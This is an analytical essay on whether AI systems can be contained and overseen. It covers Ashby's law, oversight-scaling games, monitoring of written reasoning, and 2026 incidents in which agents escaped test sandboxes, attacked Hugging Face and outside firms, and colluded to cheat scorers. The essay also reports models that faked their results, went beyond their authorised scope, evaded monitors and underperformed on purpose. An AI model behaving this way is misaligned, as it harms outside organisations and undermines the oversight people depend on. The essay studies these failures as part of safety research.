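In Luuk's digital setting, requiring authorisation reduced the superintelligent agent's speed advantage over the ordinary agent from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Luuk concludes that authorisation holds back superintelligent agents disproportionately, but this is true only of the ratio. Authorisation added about 41 units to the superintelligent agent's completion time and about 56 to the ordinary agent's. The ratio fell because a similar delay is proportionally larger for an agent that was faster to begin with. Even with the extra steps, the superintelligent agent finished sooner than the ordinary agent did without them.

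The superintelligent agent took 93 times as long in the physical setting as in the digital one, but this mostly follows from the assumption that each physical test takes 100 times as long. The simulation keeps that time fixed, and Luuk admits that this leaves out better instruments, which could make later tests much faster.

A more serious limitation is that every simulated agent waits for authorisation and eventually gets it. In practice, authorisation could work better, because real reviewers can refuse, or worse, because an agent might find a way round it. The simulation shows how much delay authorisation would cause if agents could not get round it, which Bostrom doubts.

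Luuk also grants that the bottleneck is weakest in purely digital domains, where an agent can test ideas at the speed of a computer. Computers can check mathematical proofs without a laboratory, for example, and *AI #196*, a newsletter from November 2026, describes new proofs by AI systems as coming "fast and furious". Much of the harm that a coding agent could do to a firm is digital too. Luuk's remedy is to require physical keys or approval by several people, so that even an attack at machine speed has to wait for somebody to act.

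### Many copies at once

Luuk's formula describes one agent, but a developer can run thousands of copies of the same system. If *n* agents each test a hypothesis at the same time, and each has a chance *p* of picking a productive one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For twelve ordinary agents with *p* = 0.19, this is 92%, slightly higher than the 91% for one superintelligent agent. Running more agents can therefore make up for lower intelligence if the tests require few enough resources to run in parallel. The calculation assumes that the agents choose independently, but copies of one system may tend to make the same choices.

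Copies of an AI help much less when each discovery depends on the one before. If ten discoveries have to come in order and each needs a month-long test, the work takes at least ten months, however many copies are running. Luuk gives this reply to people who expect parallel experiments to remove the bottleneck. He adds that running many experiments takes permission and resources, which people can withhold. But if each test takes a second, the same ten discoveries could take ten seconds.

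Copies would also make persuasion easier. One agent that approached the firm's engineers fifty times would be conspicuous, but a thousand copies could each approach a different person at a different firm. A reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the technical publisher O'Reilly argues that acting at such volume and speed is a separate risk that their essay only touches on.

### Does every system have a fatal flaw?

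Luuk denies that superintelligence alone would make restricting access futile. He accepts that it would be futile, leaving alignment as the only protection, if every sufficiently complex system contained a flaw leading to critical authority and a superintelligence was sure to find it. But the agent would have to locate the flaw, have the information and access needed to exploit it, and act before anyone responded. *The Power of Intelligence* similarly questions treating a superintelligence's power as practically unbounded, since a superintelligence would still have to obey the laws of physics.

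Whether an agent can find and use such a flaw depends on the system around it. A large company network almost certainly has such flaws, and AI agents that were not superintelligent broke into real companies in 2026. A low-bandwidth oracle offers far fewer openings. Between these extremes, research on simpler barriers and better authorisation could let people safely contain more capable systems. In the funding dilemma, then, a system's intelligence does not by itself determine whether research can help. Firms would still have to use the results, and Luuk concedes that commercial pressure favours giving agents broad access and removing the approval steps that slow them down.

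## Does oversight weaken as systems outgrow their overseers?

Restricting an AI system's access is rarely enough to control it, because somebody still has to decide what access to allow and check how the system uses it. If that checking gets worse as the capability gap between systems and their overseers widens, people could lose control even if every restriction holds. The oldest argument that this must happen comes from cybernetics, the study of how machines, animals and organisations regulate themselves.

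### A dial with six positions

In the 1950s, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby formulated the law of requisite variety. Under this law, a controller needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances that call for different responses.

Suppose a dial has six positions, numbered 0 to 5, and only 0 is safe. Somebody turns it to any position they like. A controller can see the dial, but she can only leave it alone or move it forward one notch (from 5, it moves to 0). If she moves it whenever it is on an odd number, it always ends on 0, 2 or 4. However intelligent she is, she cannot reduce the number of possible final positions below three, because each can be reached from only two starting positions. To return the dial to 0 every time, she needs six responses, one for each starting position.

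*The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents in companies, applies the law to human oversight. The variety of what agents do grows very fast with their number, tools and autonomy, while the variety one person can handle stays fixed. Unaided human oversight therefore "fails mathematically, not managerially". For example, if the firm's coding agent chooses among ten actions at each step, it can carry out ten billion ten-step sequences, and no team could prepare a response to each.

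But the law counts only disturbances that need different responses. If the controller had a button that returned the dial to 0 from any position, one response would be enough. Similarly, the firm can discard the agent's changes to its source code and restore last night's copy, whichever of the ten billion sequences the agent carried out. It has no such response for customer records that have already left the firm.

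A controller who can limit which situations arise also needs fewer responses. If she can restrict the dial to 0 and 5, her original two responses are enough. Cutting the agent's available actions from ten to two reduces the possible ten-step sequences from ten billion to 1,024. The management theorist Stafford Beer drew the same lesson from Ashby. According to *The CASE Framework*, Beer held that people can maintain oversight only if they increase the overseer's variety and reduce that of whatever they oversee.

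People can also choose which situations they review. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that agents make most changes under automatic checks, and that people approve only those that alter a recorded decision or an agreement between parts of the software. If 20 of the 10,000 changes a day need approval, ten reviewers have two each. Picking out those 20 is difficult. If the agent picks them, it determines what people see. A fixed rule, such as sending people every change to a file that handles customer data, avoids this but misses important changes to other files.

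Under Ashby's law, a more intelligent agent is harder to control only if it produces more situations that each need their own response. This is likely if the agent can use a network freely, and much less likely if it can only choose from a short list of actions.

### Does intelligence make a system unpredictable?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum connect oversight to intelligence through prediction. They argue that predicting a system's behaviour is a more basic problem than aligning it, since nobody can call a system aligned without predicting that it will tend to bring about acceptable outcomes. They also suspect that systems become less predictable as they become more intelligent. Intelligence is closely tied to the ability to predict, so if a less intelligent system can easily predict a more intelligent one, the second is arguably less intelligent than it seemed.

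This argument is more convincing for single actions than for results. A club chess player cannot predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict very confidently who will win. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a similar example, the Go program AlphaGo, and reply that such forecasts depend on knowing what the system is trying to achieve. For example, a robot trained to find a red square in a maze may have learned to prefer red floors, and may start painting the ground once it has access to paint. This is a good reply, but the obstacle it identifies is our ignorance of the robot's goals, and we could be ignorant of a stupid robot's goals too.

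Their main argument is that nobody can build a reliable safety predictor for a highly intelligent system:

1. No intelligent system can know for certain what it will conclude before it has thought the matter through.
2. A safety predictor has to be simpler than the system it is for.
3. A sufficiently intelligent system can use any method that is simpler than itself, including its own safety predictor.
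4. The system could then know for certain where its thinking about harmful actions would lead, without doing the thinking.
5. This contradicts the starting assumption, so there is no such predictor.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that the starting assumption is an intuition, though it is a plausible one. Still, a system can know something about its conclusion in advance. A diner knows before choosing that she won't be served a dish the restaurant doesn't make. Similarly, a safety predictor needs to know only that the result will stay within certain limits. Moon and Varshney, for example, prove that an agent's software passes on only permitted actions, and their proof doesn't show what the model will decide.

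The predictor doesn't have to be simpler than the system either. The firm could run a copy of its agent in a replica of its network and watch what happens. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that a predictor as intelligent as the system would itself need predicting, but the copy can do little harm if nothing in the replica is real. A more serious problem is that nobody can reproduce every situation the agent will meet, and the agent may behave differently if it recognises the replica. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, finds that models now regularly recognise test prompts as tests.

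To use its own predictor, the system would also need its own program as input, and developers could withhold that program. This is ordinary containment, and it fails only if the system obtains the file. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this kind of restriction ad hoc, because nobody knows how to build a flexible learner that cannot learn one particular simple thing, but withholding a file does not require building such a learner.

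Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that the argument does not apply to predictions that are merely probable, which people make about themselves all the time, for instance that they will not have ice cream for dinner. But they argue that where extinction is possible, even a probabilistic method needs a provable margin of error. They also cite a 1970 theorem by Ashby and Roger Conant, often summarised as saying that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. They infer that an overseer would have to be about as complex as the AI, and so might be just as dangerous.

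This does not follow, because a regulator has to represent only the differences it must respond to, which may be far fewer than the differences inside the system. For example, a perfect controller's "model" of the dial is a list of six positions with a move for each. The list doesn't include how the dial works or why somebody turned it.

The demand for a margin of error is harder to answer. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, points out that a branch of control theory for noisy, uncertain systems can aim for safety limits that hold with high probability. But Perrier's worked example assumes that a model's safety score depends on its internal parameters in a simple, known way, apart from random noise. Nobody knows such a relationship for a large language model. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are therefore right that provable margins are missing, though they say their argument should not yet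 discourage any safety research.

### Guards and Houdinis

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to measure how oversight changes with the capability gap between overseer and system. They had language models play games in which a "Houdini" tries to get something past a "Guard", and rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess. Equally rated players each win half their games, while a player rated 400 points higher wins ten out of eleven.

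Engels and colleagues gave each model one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, then compared both with its general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. A 400-point gap there means voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time.

The researchers expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat until it was able enough to play at all, then rise with general ability, and level off once it played perfectly. The levelling off matters for control because greater ability poses little threat to an overseer who can choose a task where perfect play is easy to reach. At noughts and crosses, for example, a superintelligence can only draw with a competent child.

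Four of the games represent kinds of oversight. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy through discussion. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, a Guard inspects programs for hidden flaws. In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape from its monitor, and another language model narrates the result.

| Game | Role that gains more from general ability | Estimated Guard success at a 400-point gap |
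|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guard | 9.4% |

The percentages are estimates from lines fitted to the ratings, and they allow for extra overseers at intermediate levels where these would help. The result for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. In the other games, a Guard playing at random would almost never win.

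In three of the four games, general ability improved the Guard's play more than the Houdini's. In Debate and Wargames, stronger Houdinis did hardly any better than weaker ones. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis were more likely to produce a flaw that worked, but even there they were no better at hiding it. So the results do not suggest that ability inherently favours evasion. Guards do badly in the table because they are 400 points weaker than the Houdinis.

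Engels and colleagues told the Houdinis to misbehave, so the games don't measure how often a real system would try. The hidden flaws were simple and often obvious to people. Wargames depends heavily on the narrator's habits, and the same invented scientist appeared in 12% of the stories. Most importantly for containment, a real overseer can take away a system's tools, call in other people, or shut the system down on suspicion alone. But a real system may get many more attempts than a game allows, and it may need to succeed only once.

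### A chain of overseers

If one overseer cannot check a much more capable system, several might do it in steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next if it passes. Each check is easier, but the whole process fails if any check fails.

How this balances out depends on the Guard's advantage, meaning how far its rating exceeds the Houdini's when both have the same general ability. Suppose the total gap is 800 points, the Guard's advantage is *A* points, and a point of general ability adds a point to either role. With *n* equal links, the chance that every Guard wins is

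1 / (1 + 10^((800/*n* − *A*)/400))ⁿ.

When the Guard has a 400-point advantage, a single overseer succeeds 9% of the time. A chain of four links raises this to 33%, but twenty links lower it to 9% again because there are twenty chances to fail. With an 800-point advantage, one overseer succeeds half the time and five links succeed 88% of the time. If the Guard has no advantage, a single overseer succeeds about 1% of the time and adding links lowers the rate, though only slightly with two.

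The formula assumes that the links fail independently, which is doubtful for overseers trained in the same way. Engels and colleagues also measured only single steps. A model that wrongly passed its check would then check the next model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls the unverified alignment of overseer AIs a core research gap. It adds that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, which may make the oversight itself hard for people to understand.

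### Reading a model's reasoning

One of the largest advantages overseers have today is that many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. The written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, but monitors can often catch misconduct by reading it.

This advantage has shrunk. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested 13 models in March 2026 and found that they could not reliably control their written reasoning, even when told just to avoid certain words. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra reported that the new model controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes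 got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

OpenAI says its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade. But the standard tests also show less incriminating information than they did with earlier models, according to the model's system card, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*.

Greater ability probably explains part of this. A model has to write down its reasoning only when a task is too hard to do without writing, and fewer tasks are that hard as models improve. In *Think Fast*, Gould, Ward and colleagues (2026) tested models on more than 30,000 questions without letting them write any reasoning. They measured each model's ability by the time a person would need for tasks that the model gets right half the time. That time has doubled roughly every year for six years, and was just over three minutes for GPT-5.5. Their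 median forecast is that it could pass 25 minutes by 2030, though they stress the uncertainty.

The relationship reverses when a problem takes more steps than a model can manage internally. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) found that on such problems, larger models followed their written steps more consistently than smaller ones, even after the experimenters had altered a step. The models had up to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The result fits OpenAI's suggestion that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. If Gould and colleagues' trend continues and developers do nothing to speed it up, then for some years a plan that takes weeks to work out would still leave a written trail.

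Developers' choices also affect how easily a model can be monitored. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found a model of an unusual design about as easy to monitor as its conventional counterpart, although the unusual one wrote less. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that further training can make a model's reasoning more informative about what it will do, sometimes more so than it was originally. The experiments used models that researchers had built to have monitoring problems, so it isn't clear that the method would work on Astra. *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that penalising models during training for cheating on tests can teach them to evade monitoring rather than stop cheating.

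### More capable and better behaved

An overseer also has less to catch if more capable systems behave better, and OpenAI reports that Astra does. It says Astra stays within its authorised scope more reliably than Sol, and that monitors flagged it for serious misconduct about half as often in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. If those monitors rely partly on written reasoning, however, some of the apparent improvement may be misconduct they missed. A fall in flags becomes weaker evidence of better behaviour as Astra gets better at keeping incriminating information out of its reasoning.

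The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that general-purpose AI systems are, on the whole, becoming more reliable, secure and trustworthy, but that early evidence suggests more capable systems are more likely to exploit mistakes in the feedback they receive. In one experiment it cites, feedback from people made models better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. The report, which appeared seven months before Astra, concludes that the evidence is too limited to determine how today's behaviour will change as systems become more capable.

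More capable models can also help overseers. Stronger models made better Guards in most of the games that Engels and colleagues studied, and Anthropic's automated researchers found training methods that reduced known faults in other models. Overseers who can use such models need not rely on their own intelligence alone to keep up, provided they have good reason to trust the models.

### A law, a trend or a matter of design?

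If the total gap in a chain of overseers doubles, the chain needs twice as many links of the same size, and its chance of success is squared. That chance falls from 33% to 11% when the Guard has a 400-point advantage, and from 88% to 78% when the advantage is 800 points. Oversight weakens in both cases, but it collapses with the smaller advantage and remains useful for much longer with the larger one.

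Control therefore tends to weaken as the capability gap grows, but how quickly depends on design. The weakening would be unavoidable if something prevented designers from increasing the overseer's advantage as the gap grew. Ashby's law does not prevent this, because designers can restrict what a system does and which decisions reach people. The self-prediction argument at most rules out certainty. But nobody has shown that the advantage can keep up with the gap indefinitely, and no experiment has tested oversight of a system far more capable than any person.

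Design choices can also weaken oversight. Astra reportedly uses a design that lets the model do more reasoning before it writes anything. Experts who spoke to Fortune for *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) worried less about Astra than about competitors taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Research can show developers how to keep their models' reasoning readable, but those who follow the advice may have to give up some efficiency that their rivals keep.

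## What do the incidents of 2026 show about containment in practice?

In the first seven months of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of real organisations while the companies were testing the agents' hacking ability. None of the agents was superintelligent, and every test had a boundary meant to keep them out of outsiders' systems. The optimistic side of the funding dilemma assumes that ordinary precautions will contain agents like these.

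Developers run such tests before release to find out what safeguards a model needs, so they switch off many of the protections in the versions customers use. In a typical exercise, called capture the flag, the agent must break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. If the boundary around the exercise fails, an agent already instructed to break into a machine can reach outsiders' systems.

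### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were supposed to work alone in sealed environments with no internet access, but they could reach one shared service inside OpenAI that supplied them with software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested this arrangement, but the agents found unknown flaws in the shared service. They used the service to reach the internet and leave messages for one another.

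The boundary had already failed in the spring. Agents in training runs left their first message on 12 May and reached the internet on 26 May. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July, agents caused an outage by overloading the service, but the staff who dealt with it did not know about the messages or understand what they meant. They closed the routes they had found and rebuilt the service, but agents were back on the internet by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed and failed to act on several such signs.

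METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, a safety research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat on their tests, and some 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The investigators did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or the extent of the damage, so public information about both comes mainly from OpenAI and Hugging Face.

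The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and a limited amount of private data, and copied some of the data to a public page. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no evidence that they had altered the company's public models and datasets. On 16 July, the company was still checking whether they had reached customers' data. The agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

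The agents did all this for a test score. They had already found the answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had found them. According to Greenblatt, the most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's scorer did not check their methods, so the attack gained them nothing. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The firm's coding agent, which has failing tests to fix, has a similar goal and might also meet a fault that it cannot repair honestly.

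Some agents refused to take part, while others had doubts but overcame them. One thought it should not attack Hugging Face's systems, then changed its mind when another agent sent it permission. An agent that behaves well alone may therefore behave worse among copies of itself.

OpenAI locked away the research model and began to rebuild its test environments so that a single failure would not open a route to the internet. It now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of models at least as capable as Sol whenever they use tools in training or testing. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

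### A boundary that nobody had closed

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the company had found by the next day. A partner company, Irregular, had built the test environments. The agents were told they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, they did, so they could get online without breaking out.

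- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic later reported that it had also deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, among them one at a security company, and the agent used that company's credentials to go further.
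- An internal research model broke into a third company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed. A much larger search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

In July, Anthropic judged the first three cases to be closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the agents seemed to believe that the systems they attacked were simulated. By September, it had changed its mind, after its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 attack with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the targets were real barely changed the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had been encouraged by the research model's decision to stop, but this now looked like luck, because that model carried on in most of its reruns.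 Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless in pursuing the task.

Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is compatible with its new diagnosis that the agents' reasoning was faulty. Isolation would have stopped the agents whatever they believed, and their faulty reasoning explains why nothing else stopped them without it. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on this one layer of defence. It has since added software that blocks escape attempts as they happen, and has asked partners to verify before every test that the environment is isolated. Partners should also check that each task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for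 one outside the environment.

### Tests with the internet switched on

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident that month. It asked agents to break into a set of simulated networks and gave them internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. OpenAI says the instructions listed the permitted targets and put several systems off limits, but did not specify what the agents were allowed to do on the internet. These incomplete instructions were the only boundary between the agents and the outside world, so no technical barrier failed.

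AISI found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of the 122 runs. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* attributes two of these actions to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to an agent running on Mythos 5. The attempts failed, and AISI says it knows of no real-world harm (quoted in Willison, 2026). The institute ended the tests and quarantined the environments. Later that day, it cut off all access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

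### How long the breaches went unnoticed

| Incident | Began | Tester recognised it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | January | August | About 7 months |
| Earliest of Anthropic's other three | April | 24 July | About 3 months |
| Simulated networks (AISI) | 25 July at the earliest | 28 July | At most 3 days |

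AISI did best because its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Hugging Face also noticed its intruders before OpenAI realised where they had come from. The first two companies Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress objected that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught these incidents, since it began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure.

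Better monitoring should shorten these delays. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it was not running such monitors on these tests. The estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on its first three incidents, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Those that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the monitor also accepted the model's written argument that everything was simulated. A model's written reasoning is therefore an unreliable guide when the model has reached a false conclusion, even if it is hiding nothing.

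### Pauses, and a second escape

For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards, on the models it was preparing for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's repairs did not hold for long. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, and by 25 September it had announced a pause in all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed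 Government Sites* (2026), instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

Reuters then reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

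Vinge expected competition to favour less restricted machines. OpenAI's decisions to pause training and shelve a release are some evidence against this, since it accepted what it called significant costs and delays to its research. But it paused training after agents had crossed a boundary, and the August pause was short. The shelved release is stronger evidence of restraint, because OpenAI acted on a test result before the public had the model.

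### Configuration faults or abler agents?

One explanation is that these events were ordinary mistakes that better engineering will prevent. Anthropic's four cases fit this very well, because somebody had left the internet connection open. Even at OpenAI, where the agents found new flaws, staff had weeks of warning and had left their monitoring off. OpenAI also found that, in the same kind of test, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT.

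Better engineering could also change what the agents are inclined to do. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to its research model, and that training had rewarded this behaviour. Anthropic tested this cause by training a model on 80 real environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside companies. Before this training, the same model did nothing as serious, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. Faulty training environments may therefore be partly to blame for the incidents, and developers can find and repair them. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments in April, it flagged problems in over 10% of them.

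The other explanation for the failures is that the agents had become good enough to find faults that earlier agents had missed. OpenAI had checked its environment before the breach, and its agents got round a rebuilt version almost at once. This ability is likely to matter more as models improve. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and devices, Astra found and exploited several unknown flaws that Sol did not identify. Astra still failed most of the medium and hard challenges, and neither model solved any in the hardest group.

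AISI's September simulation appears to support this explanation. The institute tested a pre-release version of Astra against simulated targets, with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra went outside its permitted scope and completed an attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

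OpenAI, by contrast, reports that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. The security company Socket complains in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the launch announcement left out independent findings that Astra had attempted such attacks and created fake identities. Both sets of results may be accurate because they come from different tests, and an agent can respect a clearly stated limit in one test but ignore an implied limit in another.

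The AISI figures also count only completed attacks, so they combine how often each model tried with how often it succeeded. If both models attempted the attack in 30% of runs, and Sol succeeded in about a fifth of its attempts and Astra in nearly all, their completion rates would be roughly 6% and 29%. Astra would then be no more likely than Sol to attempt the attack, but much harder to contain. If Astra had instead made many more attempts than Sol, the problem would lie at least partly in its alignment. Separate figures for attempts and successes would distinguish these two explanations.

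Capability and behaviour can also improve together. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

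To tell the two explanations apart, developers could check that an environment is properly sealed, then have successive models try to get out, repairing the flaws they find but otherwise leaving it unchanged. Suppose one model finds twelve ways out and engineers close them all. Repairs are outpacing the agents if the next, more capable model finds only one, but not if it finds another twelve. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now use their models to search for weaknesses in their own barriers, so they may soon have such figures. In a review of recent internal tests, Anthropic found no case in which a model had broken through its sandbox to reach forbidden outside systems, although models had exploited configuration mistakes. The September escape at OpenAI would be evidence to the contrary only if engineers had set up the filter correctly.

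The record so far suggests that configuration faults and neglected warnings caused most of the harm, and that greater ability made one of the breaches possible. Neither explanation supports the assumption that weak systems will be contained by default. Two of the world's leading AI developers failed to take precautions that they now regard as basic. The damage was far from catastrophic, so for agents like these it barely changes *p*, the chance of avoiding catastrophe without more research. The same lapses with a more capable agent could do far more harm.

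### Why the known cases are a biased sample

METR has listed 44 cases in which leading companies' agents did things their users did not want, escaped from tests or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Calculating a failure rate from such a list would also require knowing how many runs went well and how many failures nobody noticed.

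Even where the number of runs is known, the rates differ enormously. The three incidents Anthropic reported in July involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI's incident involved ten of 122 runs, or about one in twelve. Anthropic's total includes every run in which it thought the agent could have obtained internet access, while AISI deliberately gave its agents access. Neither rate measures how often the firm's coding agent would attack a stranger, since its work doesn't involve hacking and its usual safeguards would be on. In that respect, the known cases probably make agents look more dangerous than they are in everyday use.

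The known incidents may also make agents look easier to catch than they are. OpenAI's agents drew attention by crashing a service, and Anthropic's didn't try to hide what they had done. An agent that hid its actions would be less likely to appear in the record. Some of OpenAI's agents were experimenting with this. In over 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood studied, agents had deliberately faked the recorded results of their own actions, though the fakes the investigators saw were all trials that anyone could easily spot. The known incidents also leave out companies that never searched their records, or searched them and didn't report the results.

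Figures that cover every run of a planned test avoid some of these problems. AISI found that every model it tested sometimes cheated in its hacking tests by doing something out of scope or expressly forbidden. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives rates of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and adds that models often did not admit to cheating when questioned afterwards. These rates still depend on the tests AISI chose and on what its staff could detect.

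### From these agents to a superintelligence

The agents in the 2026 incidents made mistakes that a superintelligence might avoid. OpenAI's agents misunderstood the scorer and interfered with one another's attacks, and Mythos 5 tried and failed to get money for a phone number. People regained control by ordinary means, such as shutting down the runs and cancelling stolen credentials. This gives little assurance that people could regain control of a system far more capable than these agents.

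The breaches also don't show that a superintelligence could escape every environment. A more capable agent could presumably escape the same badly sealed environments, but we can't infer from this that it could escape one with fewer openings. A forecast would need to show how the chance of escape changes as agents improve and barriers stay the same. The incidents provide little evidence of this because they involve only a handful of models and the barriers differed from case to case.

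One investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last people will get. It could be the last if agents' ability to hide their actions improves faster than developers' ability to detect them.

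## How much is safety research worth if we do not know whether containment is possible?

Funders have to decide how much to spend on safety research before anyone knows whether people could contain a system far more capable than the agents of 2026. Research on fusion power and unproved theorems raises the same problem. In a series of essays, Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out what extra effort is worth in such cases.

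### A problem of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt gives each problem a fixed difficulty, *D*. People have no solution until they have put in *D* units of effort, and then they have a complete one. For some expensive tasks, such as giving every child a laptop, they can estimate *D* fairly well. For others, such as building an economical fusion reactor, they may not know *D* to within a factor of ten.

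He suggests that people this ignorant should spread their probability evenly on a logarithmic scale. Let *x* be the least effort that might solve the problem and *y* the most it might take. If *x* is 1 and *y* is 1,000, then *D* is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. The chance that a total effort of *z* is enough is

ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Every doubling of effort adds the same amount to this chance. But doubling from 1 to 2 takes one more unit, while doubling from 100 to 200 takes a hundred, so each extra unit is worth less as the total grows.

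If people have already spent *z* dollars, Cotton-Barratt values one more dollar at

*kB*/*z*,

where *B* is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner. The factor *k* measures tractability, which is how much closer to a solution a given proportional increase in effort brings the problem. If *k* is 1/15, for example, 1% more effort adds about 0.07 percentage points to the chance of a solution.

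The possibility that nobody can solve the problem enters through *k*, which equals *s*/ln(*y*/*z*). Here *s* is the chance of eventual success. (Cotton-Barratt's own letter is *p*, which in the funding dilemma stands for the chance of avoiding catastrophe without research.)

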